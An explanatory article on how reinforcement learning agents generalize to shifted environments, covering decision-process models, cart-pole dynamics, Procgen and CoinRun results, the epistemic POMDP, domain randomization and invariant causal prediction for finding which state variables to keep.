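# How reinforcement learning agents generalize to shifted environments: causal dynamics models, change factors and bisimulation

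## What can change between the environments an agent trains in and the one it meets?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment (a game, a simulator or a physical machine) moves to a new situation and returns a number as reward, and over many rounds the agent shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms aim to solve a single environment. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work that brings causal assumptions into the field, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that agents trained this way easily overfit, meaning that they come to depend on details of their training environment and can fail when it changes slightly.

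Research on generalization looks for ways to make the behaviour an agent learns in its training environments (the source environments) carry over to the shifted environment where researchers test it (the target environment). The difficulty depends on what differs between the source and target environments, and on how much of the target the agent sees before the test.

### Decision processes

Researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

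A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r_{t+i}$$

If every step pays 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless run has a return of 100, and a run that breaks off after 50 steps has a return of about 39.5. Because chance enters the transitions and often the policy too, the same policy can produce different returns, so researchers compare policies by their expected return. The value function gives that expectation for each starting state:

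$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big(R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big)$$

The second equality is the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state.

Often the agent does not see the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an emission function maps the latent state to an observation, and the agent must choose its actions from observations alone. For example, a single camera frame shows where an object is but not how fast it moves. Stacking recent frames can supply the missing information. If the last $k$ observations and actions are enough to predict what comes next, together they serve as a Markov state (Zhang, Sodhani et al., 2020, *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter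 Block MDPs*).

### A cart that balances a pole

One standard test problem, cart-pole, is small enough to write out in full. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state has four variables: the cart's position $x$ and velocity $\dot x$, and the pole's angle $\alpha$ and angular velocity $\dot\alpha$. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, give the update over a time step of length $\tau$, here with $\alpha$ for the angle:

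$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \tau \dot x_t \qquad \dot x_{t+1} = \dot x_t + \tau\,(u - m l \ddot\alpha \cos\alpha / M)$$

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \tau \dot\alpha_t \qquad \dot\alpha_{t+1} = \dot\alpha_t + \tau \ddot\alpha$$

$$u = \frac{f + m l \dot\alpha^2 \sin\alpha}{M} \qquad \ddot\alpha = \frac{g \sin\alpha - u\cos\alpha}{l\,(4/3 - m\cos^2\alpha / M)}$$

The push has force $f$, gravity is $g$, the pole has mass $m$ and length $l$, and the cart and pole together have mass $M$. A simple reward is 1 for every step in which the cart stays on its track and the pole stays near upright.

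An observation shift changes how states look but leaves the physics and the reward the same, so the best push in each latent state also stays the same. For example, an agent may learn from camera images with a white wall behind the cart and then meet a dark wall or grainy images. *AdaRL* (Huang, Feng et al., 2021), which presents a method for adapting a policy from a few samples of the target environment, gives a change of colour in cart-pole as an example of a change that doesn't affect the optimal policy. A neural network that maps pixels to pushes can still fail, because it learned to infer the state from images with a white wall. If the noise is heavy enough to hide the pole, the agent can no longer tell what state it is in, and the best policy may change.

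Stronger gravity or a heavier cart is a dynamics shift, a change in how actions change states. Whether the agent needs a new policy then depends on the actions available to it. For a pole that leans but is momentarily still, setting $\ddot\alpha$ to zero in the equations gives $f = M g \tan\alpha$, the push that just stops it from falling further. At a lean of 5 degrees, with a combined mass of 1.1 kg, that is about 0.94 newtons under ordinary gravity and 1.89 under doubled gravity. An agent that chooses the size of its push, and loses reward when the pole wobbles, will generally need a different policy. An agent that can only choose left or right may get by with the old one, since the direction is the same, but it has less room for error. A fixed push of 1 newton can hold a still pole up to a lean of about 5.3 degrees under ordinary gravity, and only about 2.7 under doubled gravity.

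In the cart-pole task, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length, though not gravity or the cart's mass, and held that the optimal policy stayed the same, which is to move the cart in the direction the pole is falling. But in acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a double pendulum using a motor at the middle joint, they report that a policy learned with one pair of masses generally performs poorly with another.

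A reward shift changes what the environment rewards. If a cart-pole agent is now rewarded only while the cart is at a mark near the left end of the track, its old policy balances the pole in the wrong place, and the optimal policy changes. Some reward shifts leave the optimal policy unchanged. Doubling every reward, for example, keeps the ranking of policies the same. When two reward rules conflict and the agent has no indication of which one applies, a single policy cannot satisfy both, however well the agent understands the physics. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2021) notes for this reason that the policy often needs some indication of the goal. The survey also lists variation in the starting states.

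### How much the agent sees of the target

In zero-shot transfer, the agent acts in the target environment with no prior data from it. In few-shot adaptation, it uses a small sample from the target to adjust before or while it acts. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues tested the same kind of model both ways. Their model represents each environment by a vector. For the few-shot test, they estimated the new environment's vector from a few samples, and for the zero-shot test, they used the average of the source environments' vectors.

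A zero-shot agent can still adapt within an episode. Kirk and colleagues measure zero-shot performance by the return within a single episode and allow policies with memory, so an agent that infers the cart's weight from its first few pushes and adjusts still counts as zero-shot. They defend the zero-shot setting by arguing that current algorithms are often too unsafe or need too much data to learn in the real world, and that engineers who must verify or audit a policy would have to repeat the work after each update. Deng and colleagues call the setting appealing but often impractical. In the acrobot experiment, a little target data was enough for the model of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris to reach near-optimal performance, which took it at most 5 episodes on each new pair of masses, compared with 15 for a model that averaged over all the source data.

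### Models for families of environments

To say anything general about transfer, one needs a mathematical object that contains the source and target environments together. The broadest in common use comes from Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. A contextual MDP assigns an MDP to each value of a context $c$:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \big(S,\, A,\, T^c(s' \mid s,a),\, R^c(s),\, p_0^c\big)$$

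The motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender or device. These attributes form the context, which stays constant within an episode. The context could be made part of the state, but no transition leads from one context to another, so the larger process would consist of unconnected parts. If the agent sees the context and it has only $K$ possible values, the agent can learn $K$ models, one for each value. Learning is harder when the context is hidden, because the agent has to infer it from how the environment responds.

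Kirk and colleagues let the context set the emission function as well, and define a transfer problem by its source and target contexts. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is a level's random seed. The agent trains on 200 seeds and is then tested on the full distribution. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) follows the same scheme, with physical properties such as gravity and friction as the context. It holds the reward function constant and draws training and evaluation contexts from two separate distributions. But a contextual MDP assumes so little that Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove guarantees from it alone. The definition allows a new context to have nothing useful in common with the old ones.

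The block MDP adds structure on the side of observations. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, introduced the name for a process with a finite set of latent states $s$, transitions $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and an emission function $q(x \mid s)$ that produces observations $x$, possibly infinitely many. Their decoding assumption is that each observation can come from only one latent state. The observations then fall into disjoint blocks, one per state, and there exists a perfect decoder $f^*$ from observations to states, with

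$$P(x' \mid x,a) = q\big(x' \mid f^*(x')\big)\; p\big(f^*(x') \mid f^*(x), a\big)$$

The agent does not know the decoder $f^*$ and has to learn it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result that, with a good decoder, the problem reduces to a tabular one over the $m$ latent states, however many images the camera can produce.

Du and colleagues' block MDP describes a single environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends it to a family of environments that share latent states, transitions and rewards, but each environment $e$ has its own emission function $q_e$. The paper also assumes that no observation stands for different states in different environments. Otherwise, the same image could come from states with different values, and the agent could not learn a consistent value function from images. Cart-pole from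 single frames breaks this assumption because a frame leaves out both velocities. Even when decoding is possible in principle, the task can be arbitrarily hard if the environments share no observations, so the paper focuses on emission functions that overlap in a structured way, such as those that append environment-specific noise variables to the true state variables.

In a hidden-parameter MDP, the dynamics vary between tasks. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris write the transitions as $T(s' \mid s,a,\theta)$, where the parameter $\theta$ is drawn from a distribution $P_\Theta$ at the start of each task and stays constant until the next. In their example, an agent swings bats of various weights and lengths, and it knows when it has picked up a new bat but not how heavy the bat is. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the parameter also affects the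 reward and may change during an episode. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues combined the hidden-parameter MDP with the block MDP to cover cases such as a robot that sees only camera images and works under changing physical conditions.

| Model | What may differ between environments | What stays the same | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual MDP | Transitions, rewards, starting states; for Kirk and colleagues also observations | States and actions | State or observation; sometimes the context |
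| Block MDP family | Emission function | Latent states, transitions, rewards | Observations that determine the state |
| Hidden-parameter MDP (2013) | Transitions, through $\theta$ | States, actions, rewards | State, but not $\theta$ |
| Hidden-parameter block MDP | Transitions, through $\theta$ | Latent states, actions, rewards | Observations, but neither state nor $\theta$ |

### Causal graphs over time steps

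These models treat the state as one object. A finer description splits the state into variables and records which influence which. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and independent noise. The corresponding causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. In a decision process, the arrows run from one time step to the next.

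The causal graph for cart-pole can be read from its equations of motion. The new position $x_{t+1}$ depends on $x_t$ and $\dot x_t$, and the new angle $\alpha_{t+1}$ depends on $\alpha_t$ and $\dot\alpha_t$. The new angular velocity $\dot\alpha_{t+1}$ depends on $\alpha_t$, $\dot\alpha_t$ and the push, and the new cart velocity $\dot x_{t+1}$ depends on those and $\dot x_t$. Gravity and the masses enter only the two velocity equations. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris recovered this pattern from data. After training on seven combinations of pole mass and length, their model used hidden parameters to predict both velocities but not the position or angle. Compared with a single model of the pooled data, it cut the mean squared error on changes in angular velocity from $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, but barely reduced the error on changes in position.

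A variable's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. In cart-pole, the reward's parents are position and angle, but Zhang, Lyle and colleagues observe that predicting the return also requires the velocities, which determine where the cart and pole will be a moment later. The velocities are therefore causal ancestors of the reward, as is gravity. The wall's colour is not, because it affects only the image. Huang and colleagues test whether a variable is an ancestor of the reward to decide which changes a policy has to take into account. This test is safe but can include too much. The pole's length is an ancestor of the reward, yet the left-right policy still worked after the length changed.

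An intervention changes part of the model from outside. A hard intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable to a value and removes the arrows into it, while a soft intervention changes how the variable responds to its causes but keeps some of the dependence. Painting the wall is a hard intervention, and raising gravity is a soft one. In this framework, each target environment is the source model after some intervention. The difference between setting a value and seeing it matters for what an agent learns. Suppose that in every source environment a lamp happens to light up whenever the pole leans left. The lamp is a spurious variable, because seeing it lit predicts a lean to the left but switching it on does not tip the pole. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues make the same point about actions in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If doctors give aggressive treatment mostly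 to patients whose condition they sense to be severe, treatment will correlate with bad outcomes in the records even where it helps.

Inferring a graph from data requires two assumptions. One is the Markov condition, which means that once a variable's parents are known, only its own effects can further help predict it. For example, given the old position and velocity, the colour of the wall should not help predict the new position. An unrecorded gust of wind breaks the condition because it moves the cart and pole together, so their velocities are correlated in a way the recorded parents cannot explain.

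Faithfulness is the converse condition, which requires that where the data show no dependence, the graph has no connection that would produce one. It rules out influences that cancel exactly, which can happen in control problems because a good controller works by cancelling. If the agent always applied exactly the push that makes $\ddot\alpha$ zero, the angular velocity would never change, whatever the angle, and an algorithm testing for dependence would delete the arrow from angle to angular velocity. Random pushes during data collection make exact cancellation very unlikely. Huang and colleagues use both conditions to prove that the set of variables they select is sufficient and minimal.

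Three approaches build on these ideas and use the same data to learn different things. Causal dynamics models learn which current variables directly influence each next-step variable, so that predictions do not depend on a coincidence, such as a lamp that happened to light up. Work on change factors compares environments to find the few numbers that differ between them, so the agent has to estimate only those numbers in the target environment. Bisimulation lets the agent treat two observations as one if they lead to the same rewards now and later, whatever they look like. Invariant prediction, which keeps the variables whose relation to the outcome holds in every source environment, links the causal graph to bisimulation.

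## Why is training in several environments not enough by itself?

The simplest way to use several source environments is to pool them. The agent plays each episode in one of them, picked at random, and training maximizes the average return over all $N$:

$$J_{\text{pool}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{\mathcal{M}_i}(\pi)$$

Here $J_{\mathcal{M}_i}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in source environment $\mathcal{M}_i$. The formula doesn't include the target environment, so two policies with the same returns in every source environment get the same score, however differently they behave in the target. Because the lamp happens to light up whenever the pole leans left, a policy that uses the lamp and one that uses the pole's angle make the same pushes in every source environment. If camera noise sometimes hides the pole but never the lamp, the lamp policy even scores higher. Lyle (2022),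 in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, gives the example of image datasets, many of which have the main subject in the middle of the frame, which can lead a learning algorithm to treat the corners as irrelevant.

Pooling also discards information. Suppose the lamp agrees with the lean 95% of the time in one source environment and 75% of the time in another. With equal amounts of data from each, the lamp agrees with the lean 85% of the time in the pooled data. Only comparing the two environments shows that the lamp's reliability varies.

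Even if the training environments share no coincidence, an agent can do well on the pooled objective by memorizing. If there are few environments, a large network can learn to recognize each one and repeat what worked there.

### How many levels does an agent need?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using CoinRun, a platform game they built for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. Each level is generated from a random seed, so the supply is practically endless. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that met a new level in every episode, about 2 million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm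 that improves the policy in small steps. They tested each agent on unseen levels, with no further training, and repeated the experiment five times with two image-processing networks. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Smaller network: training levels | Smaller network: unseen levels | Larger network: training levels | Larger network: unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
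| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks failed on a third of the new ones. The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels before its score on new levels came within two points of its training score. In a second game, where the agent navigated random mazes while seeing only the cells around it, the gap between the two scores was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and closed at about 128,000.

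In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen, with 100 to 100,000 training levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough, which the researchers attribute to easy levels preparing the agent for hard ones. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as classic Atari benchmarks in effect do. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in a shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

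Researchers still use the 200-level version of Procgen and have not solved it. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports a significant improvement from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between state variables. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports gains that vary from game to game.

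Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with random play on the same levels, a check that most studies omit. In heist, a maze game with locks and keys, PPO agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on their 200 training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels, they scored 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The agents had learned something about their training levels, but none of it measurably helped on others. Keshari worked alone with a small computing budget, and agents with more training may do better. But the heist curve that Cobbe and colleagues published for the same 200-level setting also ends near the random-play score.

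### Uncertainty about a task that is fully visible

Image classifiers can also score lower in testing than in training, and the usual advice there is to pick the most likely label and accept some errors. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this advice can fail badly when an agent acts repeatedly. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in each new zoo. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so the map strategy has the higher return. In new zoos, it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, peeking would have been better.

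To see how large the loss can be, suppose a new zoo has three windowless enclosures, A, B and C. Given what the robot learned from its training maps, the otters are in A with probability 0.6, in B with probability 0.3 and in C with probability 0.1. The robot receives a penalty of 1 each time it enters a wrong enclosure. The episode ends when it finds the otters or after 20 attempts.

A deterministic policy that looks only at the map chooses A every time. If the otters are elsewhere, it enters A 20 times in a row, so its expected return is

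$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -8$$

A policy that remembers its failures tries A, then B, then C:

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.5$$

A robot without memory does better if it randomizes. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without discounting or a time limit, the best such policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. Here it chooses A about 47% of the time, B 33% and C 19%, for an expected return of about $-1.68$. In the training zoos, where the robot is certain of every map, all three policies go straight to the otters and score 0. Pooled training therefore does not favour the policies that recover from mistakes.

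Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general model. Let $D$ be everything the agent experienced in training, and let $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$ be the probability, given $D$, that the true environment is $\mathcal{M}$. In the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty concerns the agent's knowledge), each episode begins with a random draw of an environment from this distribution. The agent sees the state as usual, but not which environment it is in. Its expected return is

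$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

An agent can be trained to maximize its average return over the environments it might be in, whereas pooled training averages only over those it has already met. This average equals the expected return at test time if environments really are drawn from the assumed prior. A task whose state is fully visible then becomes partially observed, because limited training leaves the agent unsure what the state implies. The best policy generally needs memory, since each failure is evidence about which environment the agent is in. The result depends on the prior, however, and gives no guarantee for a target environment that the prior rules out.

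A policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 95% of environments and loses 39 per step in the other 5%, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 95% of environments but averages $-1$ per step across all of them. Tossing a coin between acting and doing nothing averages $-0.5$, which is better but still worse than always doing nothing.

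To check that standard algorithms make the zookeeper's mistake, Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess the label of a clothing photograph until it answered correctly. They trained it on 10,000 images with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. On new images, when the agent's first guess was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. Two other versions performed equally well in training but did better on new images. One eliminated failed guesses, and the other guessed at random after its first error.

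LEEP is an approximation for video games, where nobody can compute $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$. It trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels, and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that has a high probability under at least one of the four. With 200 training levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO on unseen levels in three of four Procgen games (maze, heist and dodgeball) and matched it in bigfish. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, and LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty helped less. However, Keshari's measurements suggest that PPO is a weak baseline in heist.

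The argument also helps to explain why randomness is often useful. Cobbe and colleagues found that in CoinRun, random actions during training, or a stronger incentive for varied actions, improved results on unseen levels more than any of the four standard remedies for overfitting they tried. In Keshari's experiments with miner, a digging game, random play scored 1.17 on unseen levels. Trained agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their policy, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that in the second case they may have been repeating failed moves, as in the zookeeper example, but did not isolate the cause. In fruitbot, taking the most probable action worked better than sampling. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same kind of randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

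### Domain randomization

If the source environments have too much in common, engineers can vary them on purpose. In domain randomization, they choose adjustable factors $\xi$ in a simulator, such as friction, masses, colours and lighting, and draw new values from a distribution $p(\xi)$ for each episode. The agent learns a policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}[J(\pi;\xi)]$. This is still pooled training, but the engineers now control what the environments share. If the lamp switches on and off at random, it no longer predicts the lean, and a policy that relies on it loses reward.

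The method needs a simulator that can vary the relevant factors, and engineers have to guess which factors matter. If they randomize the wall's colour but forget the lamp, the agent can still learn to rely on a coincidence involving the lamp. They also have to choose ranges that include the target environment's values.

Training over a wide range of settings can force a policy to compromise. Suppose the simulator sets gravity to 5 m/s² in half the episodes and 15 m/s² in the other half. When the cart-pole from before is still and leaning 5 degrees, the balancing push is 0.48 newtons in the first case and 1.44 in the second. A policy that sees only the current state cannot tell which case it is in and has to use a compromise, while a policy with memory can infer the gravity from the effects of its first pushes. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this kind of randomization makes the training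 task partially observed, which may be one reason it helps, although the uncertainty it creates may not match what the agent will face in the target environment.

At a gravity of 20 m/s², which is outside the training range, the same lean requires a push of 1.92 newtons, and no training episode rewarded a push that strong for that lean. The policy may still produce it, but only if the network happens to extrapolate correctly.

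CoinRun and Procgen do not test this, because their training and test levels come from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues cite work by Justesen and colleagues, who trained agents on computer-generated levels and tested them on levels designed by people. The agents' performance depended strongly on which generator had made the training levels. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trains agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tests them on more difficult ones.

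### Would more environments solve the problem?

The CoinRun table supports the view that they would, since the gap vanished once there were enough levels. Recent work with much larger models also finds that adding environments helps. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on increasingly large collections of environments whose problems can be checked automatically. Each larger collection led to better results on 50 held-out environments. More data from a single environment was not enough, even though one environment can generate unlimited problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares 20,000 synthetic programming problems from four environments with 25,000 real contest problems. The model trained on the synthetic set did better on mathematics tests, which were outside its training domain. However, the two sets also differ in other ways,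 so the comparison cannot show that the number of environments caused the improvement.

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that robots that practised more tasks performed better on tasks they had not practised. The gain was much larger when the algorithm learned to estimate the value of actions than when it only imitated its own successful attempts. The mix of tasks mattered as well as the number, and tasks that required different solution strategies were crucial. Korniak and colleagues also state that training and test tasks must be related, because generalization to arbitrary tasks is unrealistic.

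Adding environments can even lower performance. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work from images on increasing numbers of environments, up to 200, while holding total computation fixed. Performance fluctuated and fell at some sizes. In a separate test, one model trained on a mixture of environments scored 43.2 on average, 10.7% below the 48.4 averaged by models trained separately on each. When text descriptions of the same tasks replaced the images, the drop was only 1.3%, so conflicts between the tasks' rules explain little of it. A subset of 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities with little overlap or conflict, gave better results than all 200. With computation fixed, each added environment leaves less practice in the others, so more computation might recover part of the loss. But *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic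 Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, also describes diminishing returns from adding more varied environments.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as an environment. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) uses "environment scaling" only for adding new sets of rules, not for adding tasks or experience under the same rules. By that definition, 16,000 CoinRun levels hardly count as more than one environment. The coin is at the far right in all of them, so a policy that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads right while dodging obstacles. Adding more such levels cannot distinguish the two policies, because that requires levels where the coin is somewhere else.

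## How can comparing environments show which variables to keep?

Two source environments can be enough to expose a coincidence if, for instance, the lamp's reliability as a sign of the pole's lean differs between them, because fitting the relationship separately in each then gives two different answers. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) based a statistical method on this kind of comparison in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The method relies on the fact that, in a causal model, a variable's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables. For example, the pole's next angle follows from its current angle and angular velocity by the same equation, whatever happens to the lamp. If the predictors leave out a direct cause, the relationship can change from one environment to the next.

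### Testing sets of variables

Let $Y$ be the variable to predict and $X_1, \dots, X_p$ the candidate predictors. The linear version of the method assumes that there is a set $S^*$ of predictors such that in every environment $e$

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

The weights $\gamma^*$ are nonzero only for variables in $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every environment. The predictors can have any distribution, so one environment may contain much steeper leans than another. The parents of $Y$ satisfy this assumption if no environment intervenes on $Y$ and no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its parents. Nobody has to know which variables each environment changed.

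Invariant causal prediction (ICP) then takes three steps:

1. For every subset of the predictors, test at significance level $\alpha$ whether a single linear predictor with a single noise distribution fits all the environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Return the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in every environment.

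This example uses invented numbers. The target $Y$ is the pole's next angle. The predictors are the current angle $A$, the change in angle $V$ that the pole's angular velocity produces in one step, and the brightness $L$ of a lamp that tracks the pole's lean with some error. The target follows $Y = A + V + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 0.25 in both environments. The variances of $A$, $V$ and the lamp's error are 4, 1 and 1 in the first environment, and 9, 4 and 4 in the second. These three quantities and $\varepsilon$ vary independently. The table shows how much of the variance of $Y$ the best linear predictor leaves unexplained.

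| Predictors | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 13.25 | No |
| $A$ | 1.25 | 4.25 | No |
| $V$ | 4.25 | 9.25 | No |
| $L$ | 2.05 | 7.02 | No |
| $A, V$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| $A, L$ | 1.25 | 4.25 | No |
| $V, L$ | 1.05 | 3.02 | No |
| $A, V, L$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

Two subsets pass, and the variables they have in common are $A$ and $V$. ICP keeps those and drops the lamp.

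Suppose instead that the second environment had changed only the lamp's error. With no predictors, the unexplained variance would then be 5.25 in both environments, so the empty set would pass the test. Because ICP returns only the variables that appear in every passing set, it would return none. It also returns none when all the data come from a single environment.

The guarantee follows from the intersection. A valid test rejects the true set $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever $S^*$ survives, the returned set $\hat S$ can contain only members of $S^*$, so

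$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, ICP has at most a 5% chance of including any variable from outside $S^*$. The guarantee does not limit how many variables in $S^*$ ICP leaves out, so even an empty result satisfies it.

ICP can recover all the causes of $Y$ only if the environments differ enough. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that one environment for each variable other than $Y$ is enough, if each environment intervenes on its variable alone and shifts that variable's mean or changes its noise. Two environments can also be enough if the second changes the noise of every variable except $Y$ at once, by random and independent amounts. Intervening on an effect of $Y$ lets ICP rule out only that variable as a cause, and intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others provides no information.

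ICP can also miss causes whose effects cancel. Suppose $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon$ and $X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3$, where $X_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ have the same distribution. Setting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ to zero then leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP misses both causes. Faithfulness rules out such exact cancellation. ICP can need this assumption to find the causes, though not to avoid including variables that aren't causes.

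### From the reward back to its ancestors

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues apply ICP repeatedly, starting from the reward. Their algorithm, linear MISA (for "model-irrelevance state abstraction"), uses stored transitions labeled by environment. It first runs ICP to find which current variables predict the reward. Then, for each variable it found, it runs ICP again to find which current variables predict that variable's next value, and continues until it finds no new variables.

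In cart-pole, the first round should return the reward's parents, position and angle. The second adds the two velocities, which help determine the next position and angle. The velocity equations contain no further state variables, so the search stops there and never reaches the lamp. (Some of the cart-pole equations are nonlinear, so the linear test would only approximate them.)

An agent that kept only position and angle could not distinguish two poles that both lean 5 degrees to the left, one falling at 50 degrees per second and the other rising at the same speed. Both earn a reward of 1 now. If we ignore gravity and pushes, after 0.2 seconds the first pole leans 15 degrees to the left and the second leans 5 degrees to the right. If an episode ends when the pole leans 12 degrees, only the first pole's episode has ended, so it earns no further reward.

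The algorithm's published pseudocode adds variables to the result before searching for their causes, and then skips any variable already in the result. An implementation that followed it literally would stop at position and angle. Keeping a separate list of the targets already searched avoids this.

The goal of the search is a model-irrelevance state abstraction. This is a map $\phi$ such that if $\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2)$, every action gives the same expected reward and the same probabilities over the next abstract states from both observations. The same condition defines a bisimulation relation. An agent can plan with $\phi(x)$ alone because nothing else in the observation affects its expected future reward.

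The main theorem states that keeping exactly the causal ancestors of the reward gives such an abstraction in every environment of the family. Let $S$ be the set of ancestors and $x_S$ their values. All the parents of a variable in $S$ are also in $S$. If the next-step variables are independent of each other given the current observation and action, the transition probabilities factor into

$$P_e(x' \mid x,a) = P(x'_S \mid x_S, a)\; P_e(x'_{\text{rest}} \mid x, a)$$

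Only the second factor varies with the environment $e$. It sums to 1 over all values of the remaining variables, so $x_S$ has the same dynamics in every environment.

This independence is the causal graph's Markov condition, which can fail even in a Markov decision process. In Lyle's example, the same coin flip sets two variables at every step. The theorem also requires that environments differ only through interventions on variables that are not ancestors of the reward. An environment with stronger gravity would break this condition, because the shared factor would no longer be the same.

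A set of variables that includes more than the reward's causal ancestors can work just as well during training. Suppose an extra variable has the same value in every source environment. Adding it to the ancestors still gives a valid abstraction of all those environments. But if the variable fluctuates at random in the target environment, the dynamics of the abstract states no longer match those the agent learned.

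The theorem and ICP need different kinds of variation. The theorem covers environments that change only spurious variables, but in the lamp example, ICP returned nothing when only the lamp changed. Lyle therefore allows source environments to intervene on ancestors of the reward, provided the target environments do not. These interventions can still cause problems because ICP is run with each ancestor as the target in turn. An environment that changes how the angular velocity evolves can help identify the causes of other variables, but it violates ICP's assumption when the angular velocity is the target.

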